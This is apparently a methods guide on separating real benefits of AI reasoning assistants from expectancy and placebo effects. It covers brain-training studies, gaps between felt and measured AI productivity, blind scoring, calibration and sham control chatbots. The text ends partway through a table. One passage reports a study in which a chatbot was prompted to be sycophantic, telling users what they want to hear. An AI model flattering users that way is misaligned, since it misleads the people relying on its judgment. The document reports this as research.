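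A larger study, *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement* (Waltrip, 2020), found the opposite of the original result. It was supervised by one of Foroughi's co-authors and recruited students at the same university with similar flyers. Among the 168 people in the analysis, matrix scores fell between the first test and the second, by 3.3 points out of 26 in the group recruited with the brain-training flyer and by 2.0 in the other group (d = −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.68 to −0.07). The study took place online and everyone first watched a video about placebo effects, so it was not a close replication. The brain-training group also reported less effort on the second test (4.0 out of 10, against 5.6 in the other group), though people may have said this to excuse a poor score.

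Waltrip lists the original effects as d = 0.39 on one matrix test and d = 0.51 on another. He calculated that a study needs about 104 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect. Foroughi and colleagues had about a quarter as many people per group.

### Assigning the belief at random

Parong and colleagues avoided self-selection by letting chance decide who heard what. They ran the whole study online, in these steps:

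1. Participants took ten cognitive tests over two days.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them a message and a training program. The message was that the training would improve their performance on such tests or that it would worsen it. The training was either an n-back memory exercise or a trivia game.
3. Participants trained for ten sessions of 20 minutes, then took a rigged "midtest". The researchers had secretly made it easier for people who expected to improve and harder for the others, so that experience would seem to confirm the message.
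4. After ten more sessions, participants took the original tests again, one to three days after they finished training.
5. The researchers revealed the deception and, about a week after the second round of tests, gave the tests one last time.

Because half of each training group heard each message, the researchers could estimate the effects of belief and training separately. The messages did change expectations. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, people on average rated the power of cognitive training to improve cognition at 5.24 after the positive message and 4.07 after the negative one. The "negative" group therefore reported roughly neutral expectations on average, not negative ones.

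Four of the ten tests showed a reliable advantage for the positive message. The effect sizes below are approximate conversions from the published statistics. They use the spread of scores that remains after adjusting for the first test, which makes them somewhat larger than an ordinary d.

| Test | Task | Advantage of the positive message | p after training | p after the deception was revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
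| Raven's matrices | Find the missing piece of a pattern | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.327 |
| n-back | Spot repeats from n steps earlier | 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| Task switching | Alternate between two tasks | 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| University of California matrices | Find the missing piece of a pattern | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| Six others, including attention and mental rotation | Various | Not reliable | 0.094 or higher | 0.106 or higher |

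The biggest change was on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test. This would concern someone evaluating a reasoning aid, because if a gain of half a standard deviation carried over to the argument test, it would add 1.5 items, more than the assistant's whole apparent benefit. But the Raven's result is the largest of ten noisy estimates, and the largest is usually too high. Scores changed much less on the other matrix test, which is supposed to measure the same ability. Judging by the reported p-values, only the Raven's result would remain significant after a standard correction for running ten tests.

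The combined result for all ten tests is weaker than it looks. Parong and colleagues halved the usual p-value, to 0.044, because they had predicted that the positive message would help. Halving is reasonable for a single test, where the difference can only go one way or the other. A combined test of ten outcomes has no single direction, since it can also give a low p-value when some scores rise and others fall. Without the halving, p is about 0.09. The p-value for the memory training itself likewise rises from 0.027 to about 0.055, so the study is not strong evidence for the training either.

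The researchers randomly assigned 235 people but analysed only 125. The rest dropped out, ignored the training instructions, or had missing or extreme scores. Dropout didn't differ reliably between groups, but the people who stayed may still have differed in how they responded to the messages.

After the researchers revealed the deception, the overall effect of the message was no longer significant and the advantage on Raven's matrices disappeared. That fits an effect that depends on belief, but a week without training had also passed. Studies in which people know from the start that the treatment is a placebo are also consistent with this explanation. Waltrip found no benefit from describing brain training as a placebo, and neither did *Open-label placebo treatment does not enhance cognitive abilities in healthy volunteers* (2023).

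This experiment doesn't show who is most susceptible to expectancy effects, which evaluators would benefit from knowing in advance. Parong and colleagues tested 21 personal characteristics, such as extraversion and belief that intelligence can change, against five outcomes. Four of the 105 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about five.

The effects of the message and the training seemed to be additive. The researchers found no sign that the positive message helped more with the memory exercise than with trivia, although 125 people are too few to rule this out. If the same holds for AI tools, comparing a working tool with an equally convincing sham gives a fair estimate of what the tool adds, whether its users are enthusiastic or indifferent.

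### Attention tests, sham sounds and sham brain stimulation

In Parong and colleagues' experiment, the messages made no difference to people's scores on a test of noticing targets away from the centre of their vision. In a 2019 experiment by Gabriel Tiraboschi and colleagues, people who had read that video games sharpen the mind improved on the same test after a short session of Sudoku, while a control group did not. Joessel and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2025 with more people and better concealment and found no effect.

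Gonçalves, Tiraboschi and colleagues (2026), in *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention*, then tried a more convincing activity, ten minutes of a virtual-reality shooting game. They randomly assigned 140 people to watch a video about the mental benefits of such games or a neutral video about taking a break. About half the participants also took the attention test beforehand, to separate the effect of expectation from that of practice. In that half, the video about benefits raised expectations but not scores. In the other half it raised neither, so only the first comparison tests whether expectations affect scores. With 77 people, that comparison could reliably detect only effects of around 0.6 standard deviations or more.

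Telling people that something will harm their performance may affect them more than telling them it will help. In *Beyond expectations* (*Psychological Research*, 2026), Barbon, Villa-Sánchez and colleagues tested adults aged 65 to 80 online. Participants tried to spot an occasional odd tone or circle before and after hearing four minutes of an inert sound. The researchers told one group that the sound would help their attention, another that it would harm it, and a control group that it did nothing. They analysed results from 79 people for the tones and 86 for the circles.

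In the tone analysis, 47% of the "helped" group expected to improve, compared with none of the controls, but the two groups performed about the same. The "harmed" group did worse than the controls on both tasks, even though few of its members said they expected to. On the tone task, they didn't improve with practice, while the other groups did, and on the circle task they got worse.

Their result is uncertain because the groups already differed before the sound played, and because the researchers compared changes over some 3,300 data points as if everyone in a group improved or declined at the same rate. That assumption can make a difference look more certain than it is, as in Kloft and colleagues' analysis of the fake AI.

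Expectations have changed people's ratings of their own performance more dependably than the performance itself. In *Cognition and the Placebo Effect*, 36 people did a quick-reaction task while hearing tones that supposedly stimulated or inhibited the brain. The researchers first rigged the task so that people succeeded 75% of the time with the "helpful" tone, 60% with a neutral one and 45% with the "harmful" one. Once they stopped rigging it, the tones made no detectable difference to speed or accuracy, but participants still thought they had done better with the "helpful" tone than with the neutral one (d = 0.56) or the "harmful" one (d = 0.99). Two follow-up experiments on working memory used a story about posture and fake nasal sprays to create expectations, and positive expectations again did not raise scores.

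Expectations can also affect scores. *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals* reports an experiment in which 80 people, in five groups of 16, learned by trial and error which of two symbols paid out more often. Two of the groups received fake brain stimulation. One was told it would help and had practised with it a day earlier on an easier version of the task. The other was told it would hurt and had practised with it on a harder version. Compared with people who had practised the same version without any stimulation, the first group chose better and the second chose worse. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the estimates amount to about 84.5% in the first group and 73% in the second.

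Those figures again come from a model that assumes everyone in a group changed equally from one day to the next, a strong assumption with 16 people per group. The same researchers had earlier found that fake stimulation improved learning without changing what people expected or noticed, so people's ratings are an imperfect guide to whether belief has affected their scores, in either direction.

### Trials that didn't measure expectations

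Even modest expectancy effects on reasoning scores could mislead a field that rarely checks for them. Masurovsky reviewed 19 randomised trials of computerised training in healthy adults over 50, from 2016 to 2018. Only four measured what participants expected, usually with a question or two at the end. Nine gave the control group a comparable computer activity, such as a different set of games. The other ten compared training with no activity or with something very different, such as reading a brochure, and nine of those ten reported a benefit.

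Seven of the nine trials that gave the control group a comparable activity (78%) reported a benefit, compared with 90% of the trials that did not. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap between trials with weak controls and those with better controls is larger for improvement on tests unlike the training, the kind of benefit that supports a claim to make people smarter. Five of the ten trials with weak controls reported such improvement, compared with one of the nine with better controls. Chance could still explain this difference, and none of the six trials that reported improvement measured expectations. The review is also small, and Masurovsky wrote it alone for a master's course and searched a single database.

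Two of the trials show how expectation data can help interpret results. In one, participants expected more from the control group's puzzle games than from the training, yet the training group improved more on a memory test, so expectancy is unlikely to explain that gain. In another, people believed that memory training had improved their abilities, but the data favoured no effect. Without a control group and an objective test, their opinions would have looked like evidence that the training worked.

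### How much of this applies to an AI tool

An expectancy effect on reasoning scores is plausible but not established. The best evidence is one randomised experiment with a marginal overall result and a clearer one on Raven's matrices. The flyer experiment also suggests an effect, but it can't separate belief from self-selection, and later studies did not reproduce its result. A cautious evaluator should allow for an effect anywhere from zero to about half a standard deviation, and shouldn't subtract any particular figure from a tool's measured benefit.

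The estimate from Parong and colleagues may be too high for an ordinary user study, because they compared opposite messages and rigged a test to make each one convincing, which a developer would rarely do. But a helpful reply from an AI assistant on an easy practice item may also convince participants that the tool works, as the rigged test did, though none of these experiments tested this.

These trials don't measure how expectations affect reliance on an AI assistant. A memory exercise gives no hints about the matrix puzzles that follow, so believing that it works can help only by changing how people approach the training or the test. When people can use an assistant during the test, believing that it works can also change how often they take its suggestions. That effect could be much larger than any reported in the brain-training literature.

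A gain on an unaided test can still be an expectancy effect. Taking the assistant away before the test stops people from copying its answers, but it doesn't remove their belief that using it has made them better thinkers. Parong and colleagues' participants took Raven's matrices at least a day after their last training session, and the message they had heard weeks earlier still seemed to affect their scores.

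## Choosing outcomes that belief moves least

Expectancy can affect any outcome, but it can affect some much less than others. A participant who thinks the argument-checking assistant is clever can easily give it a high rating, but has to pick out more flaws to get a higher test score.

The table ranks six kinds of outcome from most to least susceptible to expectancy effects. The order is a judgment drawn from several literatures, because each experiment on fake AI measured only some of these outcomes.

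| Outcome | How belief can change it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and "it helped me think" ratings | People report the belief itself, or what they think the researcher wants to hear | Whether people like the tool |
| Self-rated performance | People who can't see their results fall back on what they expected | How well people judge their own work |
| Confidence in each answer | A trusted tool makes every answer feel safer | Calibration, once compared with accuracy |
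| Time on task | People persist for longer, or check less | Speed, and a rough sign of effort |
| Open answers marked by scorers who don't know the condition | People write more and polish more; scorers may recognise AI text | Quality of an argument |
| Answers marked against a key | People try harder, guess more or take more of the tool's hints | Correctness |

Medical trials broadly support the view that belief moves self-ratings most. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* pooled trials of placebos that people knew were inert. These placebos improved self-reported outcomes by 0.39 standard deviations, but objective measures by only 0.09, which was not significant. For placebos that patients believed were real, the paper cites effects of 0.26 on self-reports and 0.13 on observers' ratings. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which self-reports exaggerated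 treatment effects by 0.56 standard deviations when participants knew which treatment they were getting.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Placebo Responses in Genetically Determined Intellectual Disability*, patients on placebo improved by 0.56 standard deviations in clinicians' and parents' ratings and by 0.43 on direct tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures compare patients before and after treatment, so they also include practice and natural improvement. They are still a reason to treat the ranking as a default and to measure expectations even when the main outcome is a test.

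Time on task is harder to classify than the other outcomes. It can be measured objectively, but participants decide when to stop, and belief can make them work longer or finish sooner. Neither change shows whether they reasoned better.

### Effort on scored tests

Belief least affects answers marked against a key, because the scorer has no discretion. Participants who expect to improve may still try harder, and a positive message may have raised scores on Raven's matrices in Parong and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can reduce this effect by paying everyone for correct answers, since people who are already trying hard have less effort to add. They should also require an answer to every item, so that confident guessers gain no advantage over people who would have left blanks. A fixed time limit stops believers from working longer, though they may still concentrate harder.

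Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used some of these precautions. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned who could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery. Both groups spent about the same time studying. The group with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations.

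Even on this test, students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules, and the share who admitted doing so was 9.6 percentage points higher. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Proctors saw no violations in a second test a week later, and no student reported any.

### How far felt benefit departs from measured benefit

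In several experiments, researchers have both asked people how much AI helps and measured how much it does. The gap between the two figures shows how wrong an evaluator could be by relying on people's own estimates of the benefit. It does not estimate a placebo effect, because the experiments tested working AI rather than shams.

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how they would have scored under the other condition. Students who had studied without AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their scores, while those who had been given access thought it had added 3.0. The measured difference was 3.9 points (p = 0.068), with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 8.1.

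The students with access were therefore about right on average, but this is weak evidence that users' reports can be trusted. About 30% of these students had not used AI. When asked about other students, those with access put the gain at 11.2 points, so a small change in the question nearly quadrupled their estimate.

Self-ratings can also miss a real benefit. Straight after studying, the two groups rated their own knowledge almost the same, although the group with AI access then did better on the test. An evaluator with only a questionnaire would have concluded that AI made no difference. Subtracting a standard amount from the ratings to correct for optimism would have made this error worse.

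In the second of three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared expected and actual time savings from using a chatbot on small jobs, such as adding up numbers or writing a thank-you note. They had 600 people predict how long the jobs would take and randomly assigned 1,001 to do them with or without the chatbot. The predicted times were 99.0 seconds without AI and 43.3 with it, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The actual times were 93.7 and 86.2 seconds, a saving of 7.5 seconds that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On the easier jobs, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than those without it.

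People predicted fairly accurately how long they would take alone, and nearly all of the error was in their predictions about AI. Another group, who imagined getting help from a highly intelligent person, expected to save only about 11 seconds. All of these tasks take less than five minutes, so the error may be larger or smaller on longer reasoning tasks.

Using the tool didn't correct the error. In the third study, people assigned to do two jobs with AI were afterwards less inclined to agree that easy jobs were faster to do alone. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the next jobs, compared with 27.7% among people who had started without it. Yu and colleagues measured this within a single session, so they can't say whether longer experience would help.

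### Developers who felt faster

The best-known gap between believed and measured benefit comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39% longer).

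The programmers recorded their own times, so their beliefs about AI could have affected the main outcome. Becker and colleagues checked these times against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the self-reported times. The programmers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so like Yu and colleagues' participants, they mainly misjudged what AI contributed. They knew when they were using AI, and several said that being in a study had led them to overuse it.

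The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that started in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the earlier study, and with AI they now took an estimated 18% less time (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

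The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Time records also became less reliable because some developers did other work while an AI agent ran.

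In this case, high expectations probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Researchers testing a reasoning aid can avoid part of this problem by giving everyone the same fixed set of items. People who expect a lot from the tool may still leave if they don't get it, so researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group alongside the scores.

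### Self-report as a separate outcome

A developer who claims that a tool makes thinking less tiring needs self-reports, because only users can say how tired they feel. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people, found that AI users reported less effort than people working alone but took just as long. Lower reported effort may be a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, and people may have felt less effort because they did less of the thinking.

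Researchers should therefore report ratings as participants' opinions ("participants felt that the assistant helped"), never as a proxy for reasoning. They should also choose the test score as the main outcome before collecting data. Otherwise, if ratings rise and scores don't, they can too easily present the study as a success by claiming that it improved "perceived reasoning".

Question wording also matters. Participants in both groups can answer "How many of the 20 items did you get right?", and the researcher can check their answers. If the question is "Did the assistant improve your thinking?", participants may say yes out of politeness, and those who had no assistant can't answer.

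A survey METR (2026) published in May shows both the use and the limits of careful questions. The median respondent among 349 technical workers said AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR asked about value in several ways to catch inconsistent answers, but acknowledges that consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

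### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is much more useful when researchers compare it with accuracy. In a study close to the running example, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, where they included a group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-estimates. The payment makes it less likely that people were just being polite about the tool.

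Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right about 70% of the time. The simplest score is

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage correct

Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 60% right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This score can't show whether the person knows which answers are shaky. Take two users who each answer 20 items with those averages:

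| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 80% on all 20 items | 12 of 20 | 20 points | 0.50 |
| User B | 100% on ten items, 60% on the other ten | 9 of the first ten, 3 of the other ten | 20 points | 0.81 |

The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. User A's confidence carries no information about which answers are right, so the AUC is 0.50. User B is just as overconfident overall but would know which answers to check for mistakes.

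AUC needs a reasonably long test. It is undefined for anyone who gets everything right or everything wrong, because it compares right answers with wrong ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used a six-item final test and had to exclude 303 of its 704 participants from the AUC analysis for this reason. Among the rest, average AUC was 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for people who had used an ordinary AI assistant, but it did not differ reliably across the five conditions. On average, every group underestimated its final score, so people who have used AI aren't always overconfident.

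If belief in a tool raises confidence but not accuracy, overconfidence will be higher in the group with the tool. A drop in overconfidence is harder to interpret. For example, if a user stays 80% confident while accuracy rises from 60% to 75% only because the assistant hinted at the right options, overconfidence falls from 20 points to 5, even though the user's judgment is no better.

Researchers should also collect confidence ratings as probabilities. Fernandes and colleagues used a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain", but a rating of 80 needn't mean an 80% chance of being right. For the argument test, researchers could ask "What is the chance that this answer is correct?" and point out that a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance. AUC avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

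### Blind scoring of open answers

An answer key can show whether someone picked the right flaw from a list, but a person has to judge whether they could explain it, so the scorer's beliefs matter as well as the participant's. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that trials whose assessors knew who had received the treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective outcomes measured on a scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). Given the spread of scores on the argument test, that would be 0.7 points, over half of the assistant's apparent benefit. The figure is only a rough guide, because *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the comparisons between blinded and unblinded trials as low-certainty evidence. But blind scoring takes little effort, and there is no good reason to omit it.

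Someone outside the scoring team removes names and condition labels, shuffles the answers and gives each scorer answers from every group. The researchers write the scoring criteria before they see any answers. At least two people should score each answer, because scorers can disagree widely, as they did in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. In Contractor and Reyes's study, three or four scorers read each essay without knowing who wrote it or under which condition.

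Removing the labels doesn't help if the text itself reveals the condition. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, detection software flagged 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-generated, and AI access raised this by 22.2 percentage points. For the few students who had AI do the work for them, the figure was 85.7%. Graders who notice such text can guess the condition, and may reward its polish or mark it down out of distrust. The study doesn't show how often this happened. Using an AI grader doesn't solve the problem, because it reads the same text.

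Researchers can test the blinding by having scorers guess the condition of each answer after marking it. If the two groups are equal in size and scorers guess right much more than half the time, they may have recognised the tool's style or assumed that the better answers came from people with AI. Researchers can make style matter less by asking scorers to check specific content, such as whether the answer names the flaw and says why it undermines the conclusion.

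The more reliable remedy is to score work that people write after losing access to the tool. Contractor and Reyes' students wrote a second essay without AI a week later, and the groups no longer differed in how much text was flagged as AI-written. The group that had used AI still received higher marks, by 0.24 standard deviations compared with 0.34 for the first essay. The second estimate is less certain (p = 0.083), but AI-written text can't explain it.

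## Building the comparison condition

Even the best outcome measure only shows how the tool's users did compared with another group, so the result depends on what that group was doing. To isolate the active ingredient of the argument-checking assistant, researchers have to give the control group as much as possible of everything else the assistant's users get.

### Separating the ingredient from everything else

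Researchers should begin by describing the tool's active ingredient in a sentence specific enough that a programmer could delete the feature it describes. For example, "The assistant makes people think critically" is too vague, but "The assistant asks about an assumption that this particular argument depends on" would work.

They then list everything else that comes with the tool. For the argument checker, the list would include at least:

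- extra time, because people keep looking at the argument while they answer the questions
- attention, because something responds to what they write
- an unfamiliar interface in which they have to put their thoughts into words
- the label "AI"
- extra information, because a question can hint at the right option.

The control should keep all of the tool's other features and drop only the questions about assumptions. In practice, it is hard to keep the hints without the questions, so researchers also need to test whether people can manage unaided.

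For more complicated tools, the list of features to match gets long. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Draper-Rodi and colleagues (2022), in *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, compared 198 sham treatments for pain with the real treatments on 25 features, though they say it is unclear whether all the features matter equally. They also found that 77% of the trials described the real treatment well enough for someone else to repeat it, but only 67% described the sham that well. Researchers testing chatbots have little excuse for leaving out these details, since they can publish the instructions for both the real and the sham chatbot.

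How closely the control matches the treatment affects the results. Locher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which psychotherapies showed smaller benefits when the control resembled the therapy in features such as the number and length of sessions.

### From no tool to an inert sham

The table lists six controls for the argument checker, roughly in order of how much they share with it.

| What the control group gets | What it helps rule out | What could still explain a gap |
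|---|---|---|
| No tool | Practice on the test and the experience of being in a study | Everything that comes with the tool, and disappointment at not getting it |
| Usual practice, such as rereading and making notes | That the tool is only better than doing nothing | Extra time, novelty and the AI label |
| A printed checklist, used for the same time | Extra time and a general reminder to check | Novelty, the AI label and replies that fit the argument |
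| A plain chatbot in the same interface | Novelty, the chat format and the AI label | Any of several differences in what the two chatbots write |
| The same assistant without its questions about assumptions | Nearly everything except those questions | Accidental changes in length or tone |
| An inert sham | Belief alone, if people find the sham equally convincing | Replies that distract or mislead the control group |

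Usual practice means whatever people would do if the assistant didn't exist. For many people that now includes asking a general chatbot, and some developers refused to take part in METR's follow-up study because they didn't want to work without AI. If researchers ban chatbots in the control group, they may be comparing the assistant with a situation that few of its future users are in.

The checklist could be a card of general questions, such as "What else would have to be true for this to follow?" If people do as well with the card as with the assistant, there is little reason to pay for the assistant. A tie would suggest that fitting the questions to each argument adds little, but it wouldn't show that the questions are useless, because the card contains questions too.

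A plain chatbot causes a different problem. A current model could probably name the right flaw for most of the 20 items, so the control group might outscore the assistant's users by copying its answers. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an essay-writing study that avoided this by instructing both chatbots not to write or rewrite the essays or supply text that students could hand in as answers. The tool under test, MAIKE, used a structured form of Socratic questioning. It analysed the student's argument, scored the essay, drew on a pool of critical questions and reviewed revisions. The control chatbot had none of these parts and ran on a single tutoring prompt. Students didn't know the researchers were comparing two chatbots.

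With that control, the AI label is unlikely to explain any difference between the groups. But the chatbots differ in four components at once, so the comparison can't show which one matters. The plain tutor could also ask questions, so the comparison tests MAIKE's structure more than it tests questioning.

Removing a single feature gives a clearer answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared two chatbots that differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One prompt had extra wording to make the chatbot more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Another condition, in which people went straight to their final decision without a conversation, is less well matched because the conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes and gave people extra time to think.

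In the argument checker's prompt, researchers could replace the instruction to ask about assumptions. The new instruction would be to ask the same number of questions about what the passage says, such as "Which group of people is the author describing?" Researchers should compare transcripts from the two versions, because changing one line of the prompt can also change how long or how friendly the replies are.

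Masurovsky calls this an active-ingredient control and gives the example of a game for training multitasking, whose control version had the same design but only one task. Nine of the brain-training trials in that review had a comparable control activity, but all nine used looser matches, such as a computer dice game as the control for a card game.

One reason may be that this comparison needs a larger sample. If the assistant's advantage shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.5 when the control group gets the version without the questions, the effect size falls from 0.4 to about 0.17, and the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting it rises from about 100 per group to about 565. The advantage may also disappear. Locher and colleagues report that meta-analyses of psychotherapy studies that removed one component of a treatment at a time found little evidence that the full treatment works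 better than the reduced one.

### When participants expect less from the control

An active control is a control group that does a comparable activity, such as playing another game or using another chatbot. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), Boot, Simons and colleagues argue that an active control isn't enough unless people expect as much improvement from it as from the treatment. If they expect less, the treatment group can do better because of its expectations alone.

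In a set of earlier studies, people who had played action video games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who had played slower games. A University of Illinois press release, *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, describes two follow-up surveys of 200 people each. Participants watched a short video of either the action game Unreal Tournament or one of the usual control games, Tetris and The Sims. They then saw descriptions and videos of the tests and said whether playing the game they had watched would improve their results. They expected the action game to help more on exactly the tests where the earlier studies had found larger gains.

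People can therefore expect one activity to help more than another on a particular test, even if both seem equally worthwhile in general. A chatbot that quizzes people on vocabulary might impress them as much as the argument checker does, but they would have no reason to think it helps them find flaws in arguments.

The surveys don't show that expectations caused the gains, though. Anyone who watches a fast shooting game can guess that it might train fast reactions. If the training works and people guess correctly what it trains, their expectations will match the results even if they had no effect on them.

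Expectations can explain the gains only if they can also change test scores. Gonçalves and colleagues' video about the benefits of virtual-reality games raised expectations but not attention scores. *How the Design of Technology-Mediated Cognitive Training Paradigms Impacts Efficacy*, a review of training for childhood cancer survivors, cites a meta-analysis in which more believable placebos did not consistently produce larger benefits. These findings make it less likely that expectations explain all of the gains, but reasoning tests may differ, because Parong and colleagues found signs of a larger effect on them.

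Boot and colleagues are right that an active control can't rule out expectancy effects by itself, and evaluators can act on this without accepting that the earlier gains were placebo effects. The simplest step is to measure expectations. In one experiment in *Action video game play facilitates “learning to learn”*, researchers gave people a questionnaire about their expectations after introducing them to their game but before training began. In an earlier experiment, they had waited until the end, when people's answers could also reflect how well the training had gone.

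Von Felten and colleagues recommend that AI researchers use a placebo control, an active control or a measure of expectations. Boot and colleagues argue that an active control does not solve the problem of expectancy effects unless researchers also measure expectations.

Researchers can also check expectations before the main study by showing each version to people who won't take part. *Perceptions of Brain Training* suggests choosing control activities from surveys of what the public expects of them, then measuring participants' expectations during the study. For the argument checker, researchers could show people a one-minute demonstration of either version and ask how many of the 20 items they would get right with it. The check needs a fair number of people. If their answers have a standard deviation of 4 items, even 100 people per version would leave a margin of error of about 1.1 items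 either way on the difference, which is nearly as large as the assistant's apparent benefit.

Boot and colleagues also suggest misleading the control group into expecting more improvement than the treatment group does. If the treatment group still does better, higher expectations can't be the reason. But if it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the control group's expectations may have hidden a real benefit.

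### What makers of medical software have tried

Companies that sell software as medical treatment have already had to build convincing shams without a pill or device to copy. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 trials of apps and programs for conditions such as insomnia, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In about half, the control group waited for treatment or received usual care. Most of the others used a sham.

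Some shams offered a fake but plausible therapy, and others gave general tips on wellbeing. A third kind "disarmed" the program by keeping its educational material but leaving out the quizzes or exercises. For the argument checker, this would mean explaining what a hidden assumption is without asking the user to look for one.

Researchers can easily remove too much from the control version of a tool. In a trial of the insomnia program SHUTi, the control group received neither the core therapy nor a suggested time to sleep, so either difference could explain the result. The control version of Sleepio, another insomnia program, had no online community. Sleepio's developers saw the community mainly as a way to keep people using the program, so the control group may have had less reason to continue.

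In a more careful trial, researchers tested Endeavor, a video game for children with ADHD, against a word game and compared what the two groups expected. The children who played Endeavor did better on a computerised attention test, but not on ratings of their symptoms. Expectations would more likely have produced the opposite pattern, since they usually affect ratings more than test scores.

Even a sham with almost no content can produce results that are hard to interpret. In a trial of an app for schizophrenia, the control app only counted down the time left in the study. Some secondary outcomes improved in the control group, and the real app did not do significantly better. Lutz and colleagues suggest that blinding may have partly failed in the timer group, or that opening any app regularly gave patients some structure. They can't tell which, because the trial didn't report what patients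 thought of the timer. None of the 14 trials they reviewed reported checking whether people had guessed their condition. The patients might also have improved without any app.

Lutz and colleagues recommend adding a third group, on a waiting list or receiving usual care, when a sham may have effects of its own. The third group is most useful when the tool and the sham produce similar results. If neither does better than the third group, the tool probably doesn't work, at least in that setting. If both do better, the sham may contain the active ingredient, or something common to both may be enough to produce the improvement. For example, researchers who study action games chose Tetris as a control because they thought it lacked the demands that mattered, but later work suggested that it shares some of them.

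### Why language models make awkward shams

People had no way to judge whether Villa and colleagues' electrode cap was reading their brain activity, but they can judge a chatbot by its replies. An argument checker that responded to every argument with "Which word is the longest?" would lose credibility within a few items, and participants would probably conclude they were in the control group.

The opposite mistake is a sham that sounds sensible but gives bad advice. Suppose a sham's questions hint at one of the four options at random, so that they point to the right one 25% of the time. Take users who would get 60% right alone, and who follow the hint on 40% of items without being able to tell good hints from bad. The formula from the first section gives

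0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.46

or 9.2 items out of 20. Without a tool they would have got 12. The real assistant's users, with 13.2, now seem to gain 4 points from its questions, but 2.8 of those points come from the harm done by the sham. A group with no tool would expose the problem, because it would outscore the sham group.

A sham chatbot can also improve participants' reasoning. A request to "say more about that" may be enough to make someone notice a flaw in their reasoning. Participants can also type whatever they like, so they may get the treatment by asking the control chatbot to question their assumptions. Researchers should tell the control model how to decline such requests, then read the transcripts to see how often it failed to do so.

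One way to keep a sham believable is to give people text that looks like help but contains no useful information. The idea goes back to 1978, when Ellen Langer and colleagues studied how people responded to requests with an empty justification, which they called "placebic" information. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested it with an AI program that recommended food. Empty explanations of the recommendations led to about as much trust as real ones, but the study had only 30 participants.

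Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Quality Without Usefulness*. A model had predicted a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, and language models had written explanations of the predictions. Judges estimated how far off each prediction was, using the underlying data alone, the data with the right explanation, or the data with an explanation written for a different week. The mismatched explanation had the same style and format as the right one, so it controlled for the presence of an explanation.

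| Explanation | Correct judgments | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
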